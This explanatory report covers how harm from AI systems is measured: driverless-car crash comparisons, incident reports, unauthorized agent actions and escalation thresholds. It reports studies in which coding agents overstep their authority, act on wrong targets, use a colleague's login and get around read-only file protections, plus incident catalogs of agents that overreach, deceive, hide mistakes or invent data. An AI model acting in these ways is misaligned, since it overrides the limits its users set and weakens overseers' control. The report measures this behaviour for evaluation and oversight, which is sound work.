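| Threshold h | Weeks until a false alarm, at one harm a week | Weeks until detection, at three harms a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 152 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 538 | 4.4 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 delays detection by about two weeks and reduces false alarms from more than one a year to about one a decade. That seems worthwhile unless two weeks of extra harm would be very serious. The chart takes longer to detect smaller changes, and with a threshold of 4 it would take about 14 weeks to detect a doubling.

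The insurer has to scale k with the number of claims, or growth in claims will set off the alarm. A newspaper story that encourages people to complain could also set it off. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove that the agent has become worse.

### Driverless cars

Measurement of harm from AI systems is most developed for driverless cars. A federal order requires their operators to report crashes, and road agencies already had crash and mileage records for human drivers, which allow a comparison. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its mileage.

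The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Newer analyses cover more driving. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used crashes through September 2025, and Waymo's *Safety Impact* page runs through June 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an outside comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers.

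| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% lower (95% interval 77% to 88%) |
| | | Airbag deployment | 86% lower (80% to 93%) |
| | | Serious injury or death | 90% lower (78% to 100%) |
| Waymo | 271 million | Any injury | 82% lower |
| | | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% lower |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
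| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crash that a person would report to police | 68% lower |

Waymo's 95% reduction in the most serious outcome is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Accounting only for chance variation in Waymo's count, the interval is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo also lists a crash as "unknown" in this class until it obtains the police report, so a few late reports could noticeably change the figure.

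The main disputes are about the benchmark, beginning with which crashes to count. Operators report very minor crashes, while people leave many crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Jang had an AI model apply a similar standard and got 27%. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would put its crash rate about 60% below the human rate instead of 68%.

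Waymo corrects in the other direction by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag figures don't use this correction and still show an 82% reduction.

Researchers also have to account for where and when people drive. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to six times the overall average, a rise that Waymo (2026) attributes to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Scanlon and colleagues found that people driving at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers overall. Adjusting for this favors Waymo, because without the adjustment its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%.

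The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so some people would prefer a tougher comparison, but nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its bodily injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers of recent models.

Injury figures for driverless taxis are hard to interpret because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car, and that this explained about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars don't account for most of the per-mile reduction in injury crashes.

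Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers if it were compared with the first figure. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the second figure is the right comparison for a fleet.

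None of these objections alone brings Waymo's overall rate close to the human one. Results for individual cities are less settled. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction, compared with Waymo's figure of 90% for injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to police may explain the lower figure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, but the sample was small.

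Comparing total crash rates avoids having to decide who caused each crash, which can be hard. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. Waymo's comparison includes only surface-street crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it can miss harm of this kind.

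Operators write the crash descriptions, which can also affect judgments about cause. Contact data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes that Jang studied, but an AI model using the operators' descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of those 26. Jang therefore used the contact data and still found that automated cars were much less likely than human drivers to be the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash. Teoh and colleagues similarly found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

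Waymo has driven too few miles to establish whether its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers, so it does not report deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would still have about a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

### AI medical devices and other counts without exposure

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its reviewers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage. Those counts cannot show which company's cars were safer. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a system with more miles or users has more opportunities to produce an incident.

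In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving AI medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA warns that these reports alone cannot show how often harm occurs or which device is safer, because many harms go unreported and the agency does not know how many times hospitals used each device.

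Suppose one AI system for reading scans has 40 reports of missed strokes from 4 million scans, and another has 10 reports from 100,000 scans. The second system has fewer reports but ten times the rate, at 100 per million scans compared with 10. Even those rates would be misleading if the hospitals using one system reported half of its missed strokes and the hospitals using the other reported a tenth. A doctor may also discover a stroke without learning that the system had marked the scan as normal, and then nobody would connect the harm with the system.

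An incident rate is little more useful than a raw count when its denominator doesn't match the incidents counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents involving automated cars by miles driven and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while the miles came only from California, so the paper advises caution in comparing the result with human crash rates. Dividing by mileage also changed the trend from slightly rising to falling, although neither trend was statistically significant.

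Incident reports can reveal a new kind of harm even without data on how often a system is used. One credible account of an AI device confusing two patients' scans is enough reason to investigate. Researchers can also compare types of incident. Jang found that collisions with no other vehicle made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes by human drivers, but this does not show how often either kind of driver crashes. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners have repeatedly asked for more guidance on incident monitoring. Counting how often people use each system would be a good place to start.

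### Harm to one group

An overall rate can improve while one group is harmed more. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims that the insurer's agent denies each month came in through a translation tool. An update then changes the number of wrongful denials, while the number of denials stays the same:

| Claims denied | Number | Wrong before the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in English | 9,500 | 850 (8.9%) | 700 (7.4%) |
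| Filed through translation | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 900 (9%) |

The insurer could truthfully report a 10% fall in wrongful denials, even though people who used the translation tool became a third more likely to be wrongly denied. The original average of 10% also hid how much worse they were already faring than everyone else.

A random audit of 500 denials would include only about 25 from this group. If the group's true error rate were 30%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The insurer could draw an extra sample from the group, just as it already checks a larger share of denials than of payments. If it sampled 200 of the 500 translated claims, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

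Waymo's published figures show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes was also smaller in Los Angeles (65%) than in San Francisco (90%). No group in these figures fared worse than with human drivers, but the figures don't cover every group that might, such as children or wheelchair users.

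## Unauthorized outcomes

An agent can take an unauthorized action that harms no one, and a harm rate won't include it. The insurer therefore has to count unauthorized actions separately, after writing down what the agent is allowed to do.

### What the agent is allowed to do

Authority is a written set of permitted actions, targets, amounts and approvals. For the insurer's agent it might be:

- Actions: pay a claim, deny a claim or pass it to a person
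- Targets: open claims that the insurer has assigned to the agent
- Amounts: payments up to a fixed limit
- Approvals: a person must agree to any payment above the limit

An unauthorized outcome is a result of an action outside this set, whether or not it did damage. There are four main kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent pays a different customer with the same name |
| Excess scope | Asked to close a duplicate claim, the agent closes all of the customer's claims |
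| Missing approval | The agent sends a denial letter that a person was supposed to approve first |
| Broken limit | The agent pays more than its limit allows |

Separating the kinds of unauthorized outcome helps because they need different fixes. A payment system can block every amount above a limit, but it cannot determine which of two customers a request referred to. Some events also belong to two kinds. An unapproved payment above the limit breaks two rules, so the insurer should count events instead of broken rules.

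- Unauthorized outcome rate = actions with a result outside the agent's authority ÷ actions taken

### Correct payments made without permission

In one month, the insurer's agent pays 12 of its 80,000 claims above its limit without approval. That is 0.015%, or 1.5 per 10,000 payments. Experts check the 12 and find that 9 of the amounts were correct. Since the agent makes 2,000 wrong payments in all, the month's payments divide like this:

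| | Payment right | Payment wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 77,991 | 1,997 | 79,988 |
| Above the limit | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 78,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 |

A measure of task success can't replace a check of the limit, or the reverse, because the measure would count the 9 correct payments as successes and the check would pass 1,997 wrong ones. The 9 payments still matter because the insurer set the limit so that a person would see large claims before the money left, and that didn't happen on 12 claims. Payments above the limit may also go wrong more often than others, but 12 are too few to tell, since 3 errors in 12 are consistent with a true error rate from about 5% to 57%.

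The insurer's random audit would probably have missed all 12 payments. It checks 400 of the 80,000 payments, so the chance of including even one of the 12 is about 6%. A search of the whole payment log finds all of them.

Most claims are too small to break the limit, so the choice of denominator matters here too. If 2,000 claims a month were large enough, the agent broke the limit on 12 of them, or 0.6%. That rate is 40 times the first one and better measures how well the limit works.

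Tests of coding agents also often ignore whether the agent was authorized to do what it did. *SNARE* (2026) used scenarios designed to provoke unauthorized actions and found such actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks. According to the paper, established tests that score only task completion give credit for these runs.

### Three ways to count, and where each fails

The easiest method is to check every logged action against the written rules that applied at the time. Like the rule checks on payments, it finds only breaches of rules that can be written down, and it misses any action missing from the log. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to keep two records of agents' work, one of the commands agents sent to the computer's command line and one of their built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't use the command line. With only the first record, the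 researchers would have missed any breach an agent committed with its built-in editing tool.

Another method compares the system before and after the agent's work. It can reveal changes that no log mentions. In a live system, however, it also picks up changes that other people made in the meantime, and it misses actions that change nothing. An agent that opens a claimant's medical file without permission leaves the file as it was. Qu and colleagues therefore include sensitive reading in their definition. An action a is out of scope if:

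- a ∉ A, and either W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅

Here A is the set of authorized actions, W(a) is everything action a changed, R(a) is everything it read, and S is a predefined list of sensitive material. The condition holds when the agent had no authority for the action and the action either changed something or read something sensitive.

To use either method, an evaluator has to know what A contains. When a request sets the agent's authority, somebody has to judge what the request covered. If a claims manager tells the agent to "clean up the Lopez file", it isn't clear whether that includes deleting old photographs. People can disagree about such cases, and the verdicts of AI models used as judges tend to reflect the models' own expectations.

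Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. It flagged 29,896 possible breakdowns. In a second check, a model rejected 46% of these, partly because the developer had never objected to the flagged behavior.

Companies also use models to monitor agents at work. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's page for businesses that use its models, explains that a flag means an action needs review and doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed. The monitor can miss cases, and its alerts are not a complete audit history. It also runs alongside the agent, so an action may be finished before the monitor detects it. An organization that reports flags as unauthorized outcomes could therefore overcount or undercount them.

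Unauthorized outcomes are hardest to count when instructions are vague, because there may be no fact about what the user authorized. Spelling out the limits makes counting easier, but it also changes what agents do. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent could touch. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. A test that states every limit may therefore reveal little about how an agent handles ordinary requests. For an insurer, the result also suggests that stating the limits is a precaution that takes little effort.

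### Vague instructions in a controlled test

In July 2026, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how agents behave as instructions become vaguer. They used 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old file or restarting a service. Each task had one right action, and the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction by varying three things:

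- How clearly it stated the intended action (four levels)
- How exactly it identified the target (four levels)
- How far the damage from a mistake could spread (two levels)

That made 2,208 instructions, which they gave to five combinations of agent program and model. The agents worked in isolated test environments and could act without asking anyone. For each task, the researchers had listed what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. A program then compared the state before and after, together with a record of the agent's actions, and calculated four rates:

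- Safe success rate = runs with the intended action and no breach ÷ all runs
- Wrong target rate = runs that acted on something unintended ÷ all runs
- Over-scope rate = runs that did more than the task required ÷ all runs
- Overstep rate = runs with a wrong target, excess scope or both ÷ all runs

Many runs had both kinds of breach, so the overstep rate is lower than the sum of the two rates before it.

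| Agent program and model | Runs in which it acted | Safe success | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
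| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

Ji and colleagues' headline result is that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of denominator matters when comparing agents. Claude Code with Haiku and OpenCode with DeepSeek overstepped equally often when they acted, but OpenCode with DeepSeek acted far more often and so committed many more breaches. It also had the most safe successes, so a company that chose its agent by success rate alone would have picked the one with the most breaches.

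Agents performed worst when the target was unclear. Among the runs in which they acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it was vaguest, and wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the intended action reduced safe success less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Some combinations often stopped to ask a question instead, and whether an agent asks at the right time falls under escalation.

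Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing an item in a work tracker, but in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure tasks, where one setting can affect many services. For the insurer, the comparable difference would be between changing one claim and changing a payment rule that applies to every claim.

These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in real workplaces. Only one of the 32 versions of each task was fully explicit, so the averages depend heavily on how many vague instructions the researchers wrote. Two of the three models were small versions. Each task had a single right answer, so a defensible alternative could count as a breach. Ji and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a forecast for companies where people approve an agent's actions. The comparisons between clear and vague instructions are more reliable, because everything else stayed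 the same.

### Continuing real sessions

An invented test can also be too obviously a test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by taking 100 public coding sessions between developers and Claude Code and cutting each one off partway through. The model under test then continued as the coding agent for up to three exchanges, while another AI model played the developer and simulated the computer's responses. An AI judge scored only what happened after the cut.

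The researchers steered each session toward three situations and tested three models, which made 900 audits:

| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Audits with overstepping, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own login fails and a colleague's is available | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The developer only asks questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |

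The most overeager model varied by situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate with the colleague's login, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the read-only file. A company that tested only one situation could therefore easily rank the models wrongly. On a broader scale from 1 to 10, where 10 was most concerning, the models averaged 1.38 to 1.53, and about seven in ten audits scored 1.

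The agents behind the figure of 87 to 94 per 100 had not been told to leave read-only files alone. An agent could reasonably take the error for a fault and repair it. Lim and Neo therefore ran the same 100 sessions again with a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, although zero in 100 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Kimi K3 broke it in 13 sessions. Those 13 are clear breaches of authority, but classifying the original 87 to 94 per 100 requires deciding what the developer would have wanted.

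A person checked 30 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with every decidable one about logins and read-only files, but with only 7 of 10 about questions. In the other 3, the agent had changed only comments or documents. The judge had been told to count any edit, but the person thought these were too minor to matter. By the person's definition, only about 55% of the flagged audits about questions involved overstepping, though this estimate is rough because it is based on 10 audits.

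The sessions seemed realistic. Another judge compared sessions with separate real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, their originals 43% of the time, and sessions that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. Only 5 of the 900 audits contained model output questioning whether the session was a test.

Realism does not make the rates typical of real use, because Lim and Neo set out to create the situations. An organization that wants to know how often its agents overstep needs two numbers:

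- Breaches per session = share of sessions in which the situation arises × share of those in which the agent oversteps

If one session in 500 involved a protected file and the agent got around the protection in 90% of those sessions, 0.18% of all sessions would have a breach. The audits estimate only how often agents get around a protection they encounter, and sometimes not very well. In some of the login audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the true rate among agents that did is higher than 1 to 6 per 100.

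Tang and colleagues studied real use, but they counted a breakdown only if the developer objected in the conversation. They therefore missed cases where developers fixed a problem without comment or never noticed that an agent had overstepped. In 38.3% of the 16,118 breakdowns that passed both checks, the agent violated an explicit constraint, and in 10.2% it acted beyond the stated scope. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how many sessions contained a breach. Many of the violated constraints had little to do with authority, as when an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it to stop. About 90% of breakdowns took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage.

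### Incident catalogs

Several groups now collect reports of agents that went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but included only the ones it considered most interesting. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

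Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled a larger catalog of 487 records from 2022 to 2026, covering attacks and security flaws as well as agents' own mistakes. In 336 of them an agent built on generative AI had taken the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. It would be easy to conclude that about a quarter of agent failures do damage. The full catalog shows why that would be wrong:

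| How the event became known | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The share of records that involve harm depends mostly on how many flaws and demonstrations the registry contains. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall even though agents were no safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

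Incident reports can also be wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, and the sources contradicted another 2. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, which suggests organizations should look for breaches in routine work as well as in attacks.

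The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as tests, each with a control version that lacked only the reported cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. Unlike the original reports, the tests have a known number of runs, so the researchers could calculate a failure rate. They still don't know how often the same situations come up at work.

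OpenAI began publishing its own cases on 16 September 2026, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting scheme with six reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that all six occurred during training or evaluation, and that some involved concealed mistakes or invented data rather than unauthorized actions. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that there were 19 cases by 16 October. They dated from January to 6 October, and most were from May or June.

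Like the reports on medical devices, the list is good evidence that such behavior occurs and of the forms it takes, but it can't be used to calculate a rate without the number of agent runs. The cluster in May and June could mean that the models behaved worse then, that OpenAI ran more agents, or that its staff searched those months more thoroughly. The list also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents overstep more than those of a company that publishes no such list. Judging other companies by their counts would give them a reason to stop looking for this behavior.

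The dates can still be used to measure the delay between an incident and its discovery. The four cases that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. With delays that long, the most recent months will always look better than they were. The insurer could record the same two dates for each payment above its limit. If its staff usually find such payments within a day, 12 is probably close to the month's full count, but if they usually take ten weeks, the insurer should expect to find more.

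## Whether the right cases are escalated

The payment limit that the insurer's agent broke 12 times is one of the rules that should trigger escalation to a person. The insurer escalates 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims, or 10%. That rate can't show whether the right claims were escalated, because escalating 10,000 claims at random would give the same rate.

### Four triggers

Organizations escalate cases for four main reasons:

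- The system has low confidence in its answer. One way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and count how many answers agree.
- A fixed rule applies, such as a payment limit.
- The agent asks a question because it lacks information or can't tell what the user wants.
- The affected person asks for a human. In a Gartner survey covered in destinationCRM's *Companies Using GenAI for Customer Service Must Provide Access to a Human* (2026), 87% of customers called this option essential when a company uses generative AI for service.

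A fixed rule is easy to check but may have loopholes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could pay out the same sum in several small credits. Tallam would require approval for anything that gives away money, whichever tool the agent uses. An insurer could instead add up all the payments on a claim before comparing them with the limit. Escalating cases when the model's confidence is low avoids this loophole, but it works only if confidence is lower in the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

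### Which cases needed a person

- Escalation rate = escalated cases ÷ all cases
- Precision = escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all escalated cases
- Recall = escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all cases that needed a person

Precision and recall depend on what "needed a person" means. It could mean that the agent was wrong, that the stakes were high, or that someone had a right to human judgment. Suppose that 2,000 claims a month are above the payment limit and that 500 claimants ask for a person, of whom 400 get one:

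| A claim needed a person if | Claims | Escalated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's recommendation was wrong | 5,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 40% |
| The amount was above the limit | 2,000 | 1,988 | 19.9% | 99.4% |
| The claimant asked for a person | 500 | 400 | 4% | 80% |

The insurer could truthfully report a recall of 99.4% or 40%. The higher figure shows that the payment limit nearly always works, and the lower one shows that most of the agent's errors never reach a reviewer.

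Defining the need for escalation by error suits the goal of catching mistakes, but it judges each escalation in hindsight. If the agent's decision on a claim had a 30% chance of being wrong, sending the claim to a person was probably sensible even if the agent turned out to be right. A precision of 20% may therefore be good, and it is four times the 5% that random escalation would achieve. Defining need by stakes avoids hindsight, but the amount of a claim is an imperfect measure of the stakes for the claimant, who may need a small payment to restore the heating.

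A right to human judgment doesn't depend on accuracy. If 100 claimants asked for a person and didn't get one, the insurer failed them even if the agent decided all their claims correctly. The insurer escalated the other 9,600 claims for other reasons, so the precision of 4% isn't a criticism here. Calculating precision separately for each trigger is more useful, using the definition of which cases should be escalated that the trigger was meant to serve.

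The rest of this section defines need by error unless it says otherwise.

### Recall requires an audit

The insurer can read its escalation rate from a log. To estimate precision, it needs the correct answers for a sample of escalated claims. Estimating recall also requires correct answers for unescalated claims, which contain the other 3,000 errors.

A system that learns from its reviewers also gets no feedback on the cases it doesn't escalate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts with no information about how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence. The system gets that information only from the questions it escalates, where an expert's answer shows whether the model was right.

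If a model is right 85% of the time at some level of confidence, there is a 44% chance that its first five reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that estimated accuracy from those five results alone would put it at 100%, stop escalating cases at that level, and get no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system escalates more cases when few answers have been reviewed.

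Their method assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant. If an update makes the model worse at a level the system no longer escalates, nobody will notice without an audit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends regularly checking a sample of unflagged cases, including kinds the monitor is likely to miss.

The insurer estimated from an audit that its agent made between about 1,750 and 4,250 errors on the claims it decided alone. If the insurer knew that the escalated claims contained exactly 2,000 more errors, it could place recall between 32% and 53%.

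### When escalation pays

Escalating a claim takes reviewers' time and may introduce a new error. Suppose a review costs $15, a wrong decision costs $500 whether the agent or a reviewer makes it, and p is the chance that the agent's recommendation on a particular claim is wrong.

1. If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is $500 × p.
2. If a person reviews the claim, the insurer pays $15. The reviewer misses 40% of wrong recommendations and spoils 3.75% of right ones, so the expected loss from errors is $500 × [0.40p + 0.0375(1 − p)].
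3. Escalation pays if 500p > 15 + 500 × [0.40p + 0.0375(1 − p)].
4. Solving for p gives p > (15/500 + 0.0375) ÷ (0.60 + 0.0375) = 10.6%.

In general, if c is the cost of a review, L the loss from an error, d the detection rate and f the false override rate:

- Escalate if p > (c/L + f) ÷ (d + f)

The claims the insurer now escalates have an average error rate of 20%, well above the threshold. Each month, reviewing them costs $150,000 and prevents 900 errors that would have cost $450,000, for a net gain of $300,000, or $30 a claim.

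Escalating every claim would be a mistake even if reviews were free, because reviewers would introduce more errors than they fixed on claims where the agent's chance of error was below 5.9%. On the 90,000 claims that the agent decides alone, reviewers would fix 1,800 errors and create about 3,260. Recall would reach 100%, but the number of wrong decisions would rise by more than a third.

The decision is closer for the agent's denials, because 10% of the 10,000 it issues alone are wrong, just under the threshold. If a wrong decision on these claims cost more than about $570 instead of $500, the insurer should have a person review all these denials. An insurer may therefore leave denials to the agent if it counts only its own costs, but would probably escalate them if it also counted claimants' losses.

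*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler threshold that assumes the human reviewer is always right. Under that assumption, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 97% for the insurer. If reviewers make mistakes, this rule would send them many claims on which they are more likely to overturn a correct decision than to correct a wrong one.

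*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which is about junior AI agents that pass work to senior ones, accounts for the recipient's mistakes with a single reliability figure, q. At the last step of a task, the junior agent escalates if its chance of being right is below q − c/L. The insurer's reviewers get 89% of escalated claims right, so under this rule they would review claims with more than a 14% chance of error. This threshold is higher than 10.6% because the 89% comes from unusually hard claims, and the same reviewers would do better on easier ones.

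### Reviewer skill and queues

The threshold rises when reviewers are less accurate or when escalated claims have to wait.

| Reviewers | Cost of delay per escalated claim | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | $0 | 3.0% |
| Catch 80% of errors, spoil 3.75% of right outputs | $0 | 8.1% |
| Catch 60%, spoil 3.75% | $0 | 10.6% |
| Catch 40%, spoil 3.75% | $0 | 15.4% |
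| Catch 60%, spoil 3.75% | $30 | 20.0% |

The last row could describe a three-day backlog in which each day's wait costs $10. The true cost would be higher, because each extra claim also delays claims that arrive before the queue clears. Saketos and colleagues account for this effect by recalculating the threshold from the current backlog. In their simulation of a queue of medical exam questions, this made no difference when experts kept up with the work, but a large difference once cases piled up.

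Reviewers' skill also depends on their workload. If doubling their claims makes them read each one less carefully and catch only 40% of errors, some claims that were worth escalating no longer are. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on detecting covert misbehavior by AI agents. Sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehavior than spreading attention over every case, at the same false alarm rate. The experiment did not involve ordinary claims or code review, so the size of the gain may differ there.

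### Risk-coverage curves and calibration

A risk-coverage curve shows what an organization gains by escalating more cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw the curve, an evaluator ranks cases by the system's confidence, then removes the lowest-ranked ones step by step and recalculates the risk. If confidence is unrelated to whether the system is correct, the curve is flat.

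The insurer can plot points for different escalation policies in the same way:

| Claims escalated | Coverage | Risk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | – | 0% |
| The present 10,000 | 90% | 3.3% | 20% | 40% |
| The present 10,000 and all 10,000 remaining denials | 80% | 2.5% | 15% | 60% |

Adding the denials lowers the risk, but at $500 an error, reviewing them costs slightly more than it saves, because only 10% of the added claims are wrong and the threshold is 10.6%. Overall precision is still above the threshold, at 15%, because it includes the claims the insurer was already escalating. A manager should compare the threshold with the error rate among the added claims.

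The curve depends only on whether confidence puts cases in the right order. To apply a threshold of 10.6%, the insurer also needs the agent's confidence to be calibrated, so that about 90% of recommendations reported with 90% confidence are right. An agent that reported 95% confidence on every claim would be perfectly calibrated here, since 5% of its recommendations are wrong, but the insurer couldn't use its confidence to choose which claims to escalate. An agent could also rank claims perfectly while reporting at least 95% confidence on all of them, and the threshold would never trigger. The insurer could fix this second problem by grouping audited claims by reported confidence and replacing each confidence figure with the share of recommendations in that group that were right.

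### How well language models judge when to escalate

Current evidence suggests that organizations should test a model's confidence before relying on it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. The agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their own work.

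DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. In each case they told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was, asked it for a prediction, and then asked whether to act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same developer, so swapping one for the other could greatly change an organization's escalation rate.

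The researchers also estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but under particular conditions its confidence ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and was allowed to reason for longer. Fine-tuning a smaller model on worked examples raised its share to nearly 100%. But that model's prompt included an accuracy figure, from which it could calculate whether to escalate. Without the figure, its share fell to about 84%. An insurer's agent would rarely have such a figure for an individual claim.

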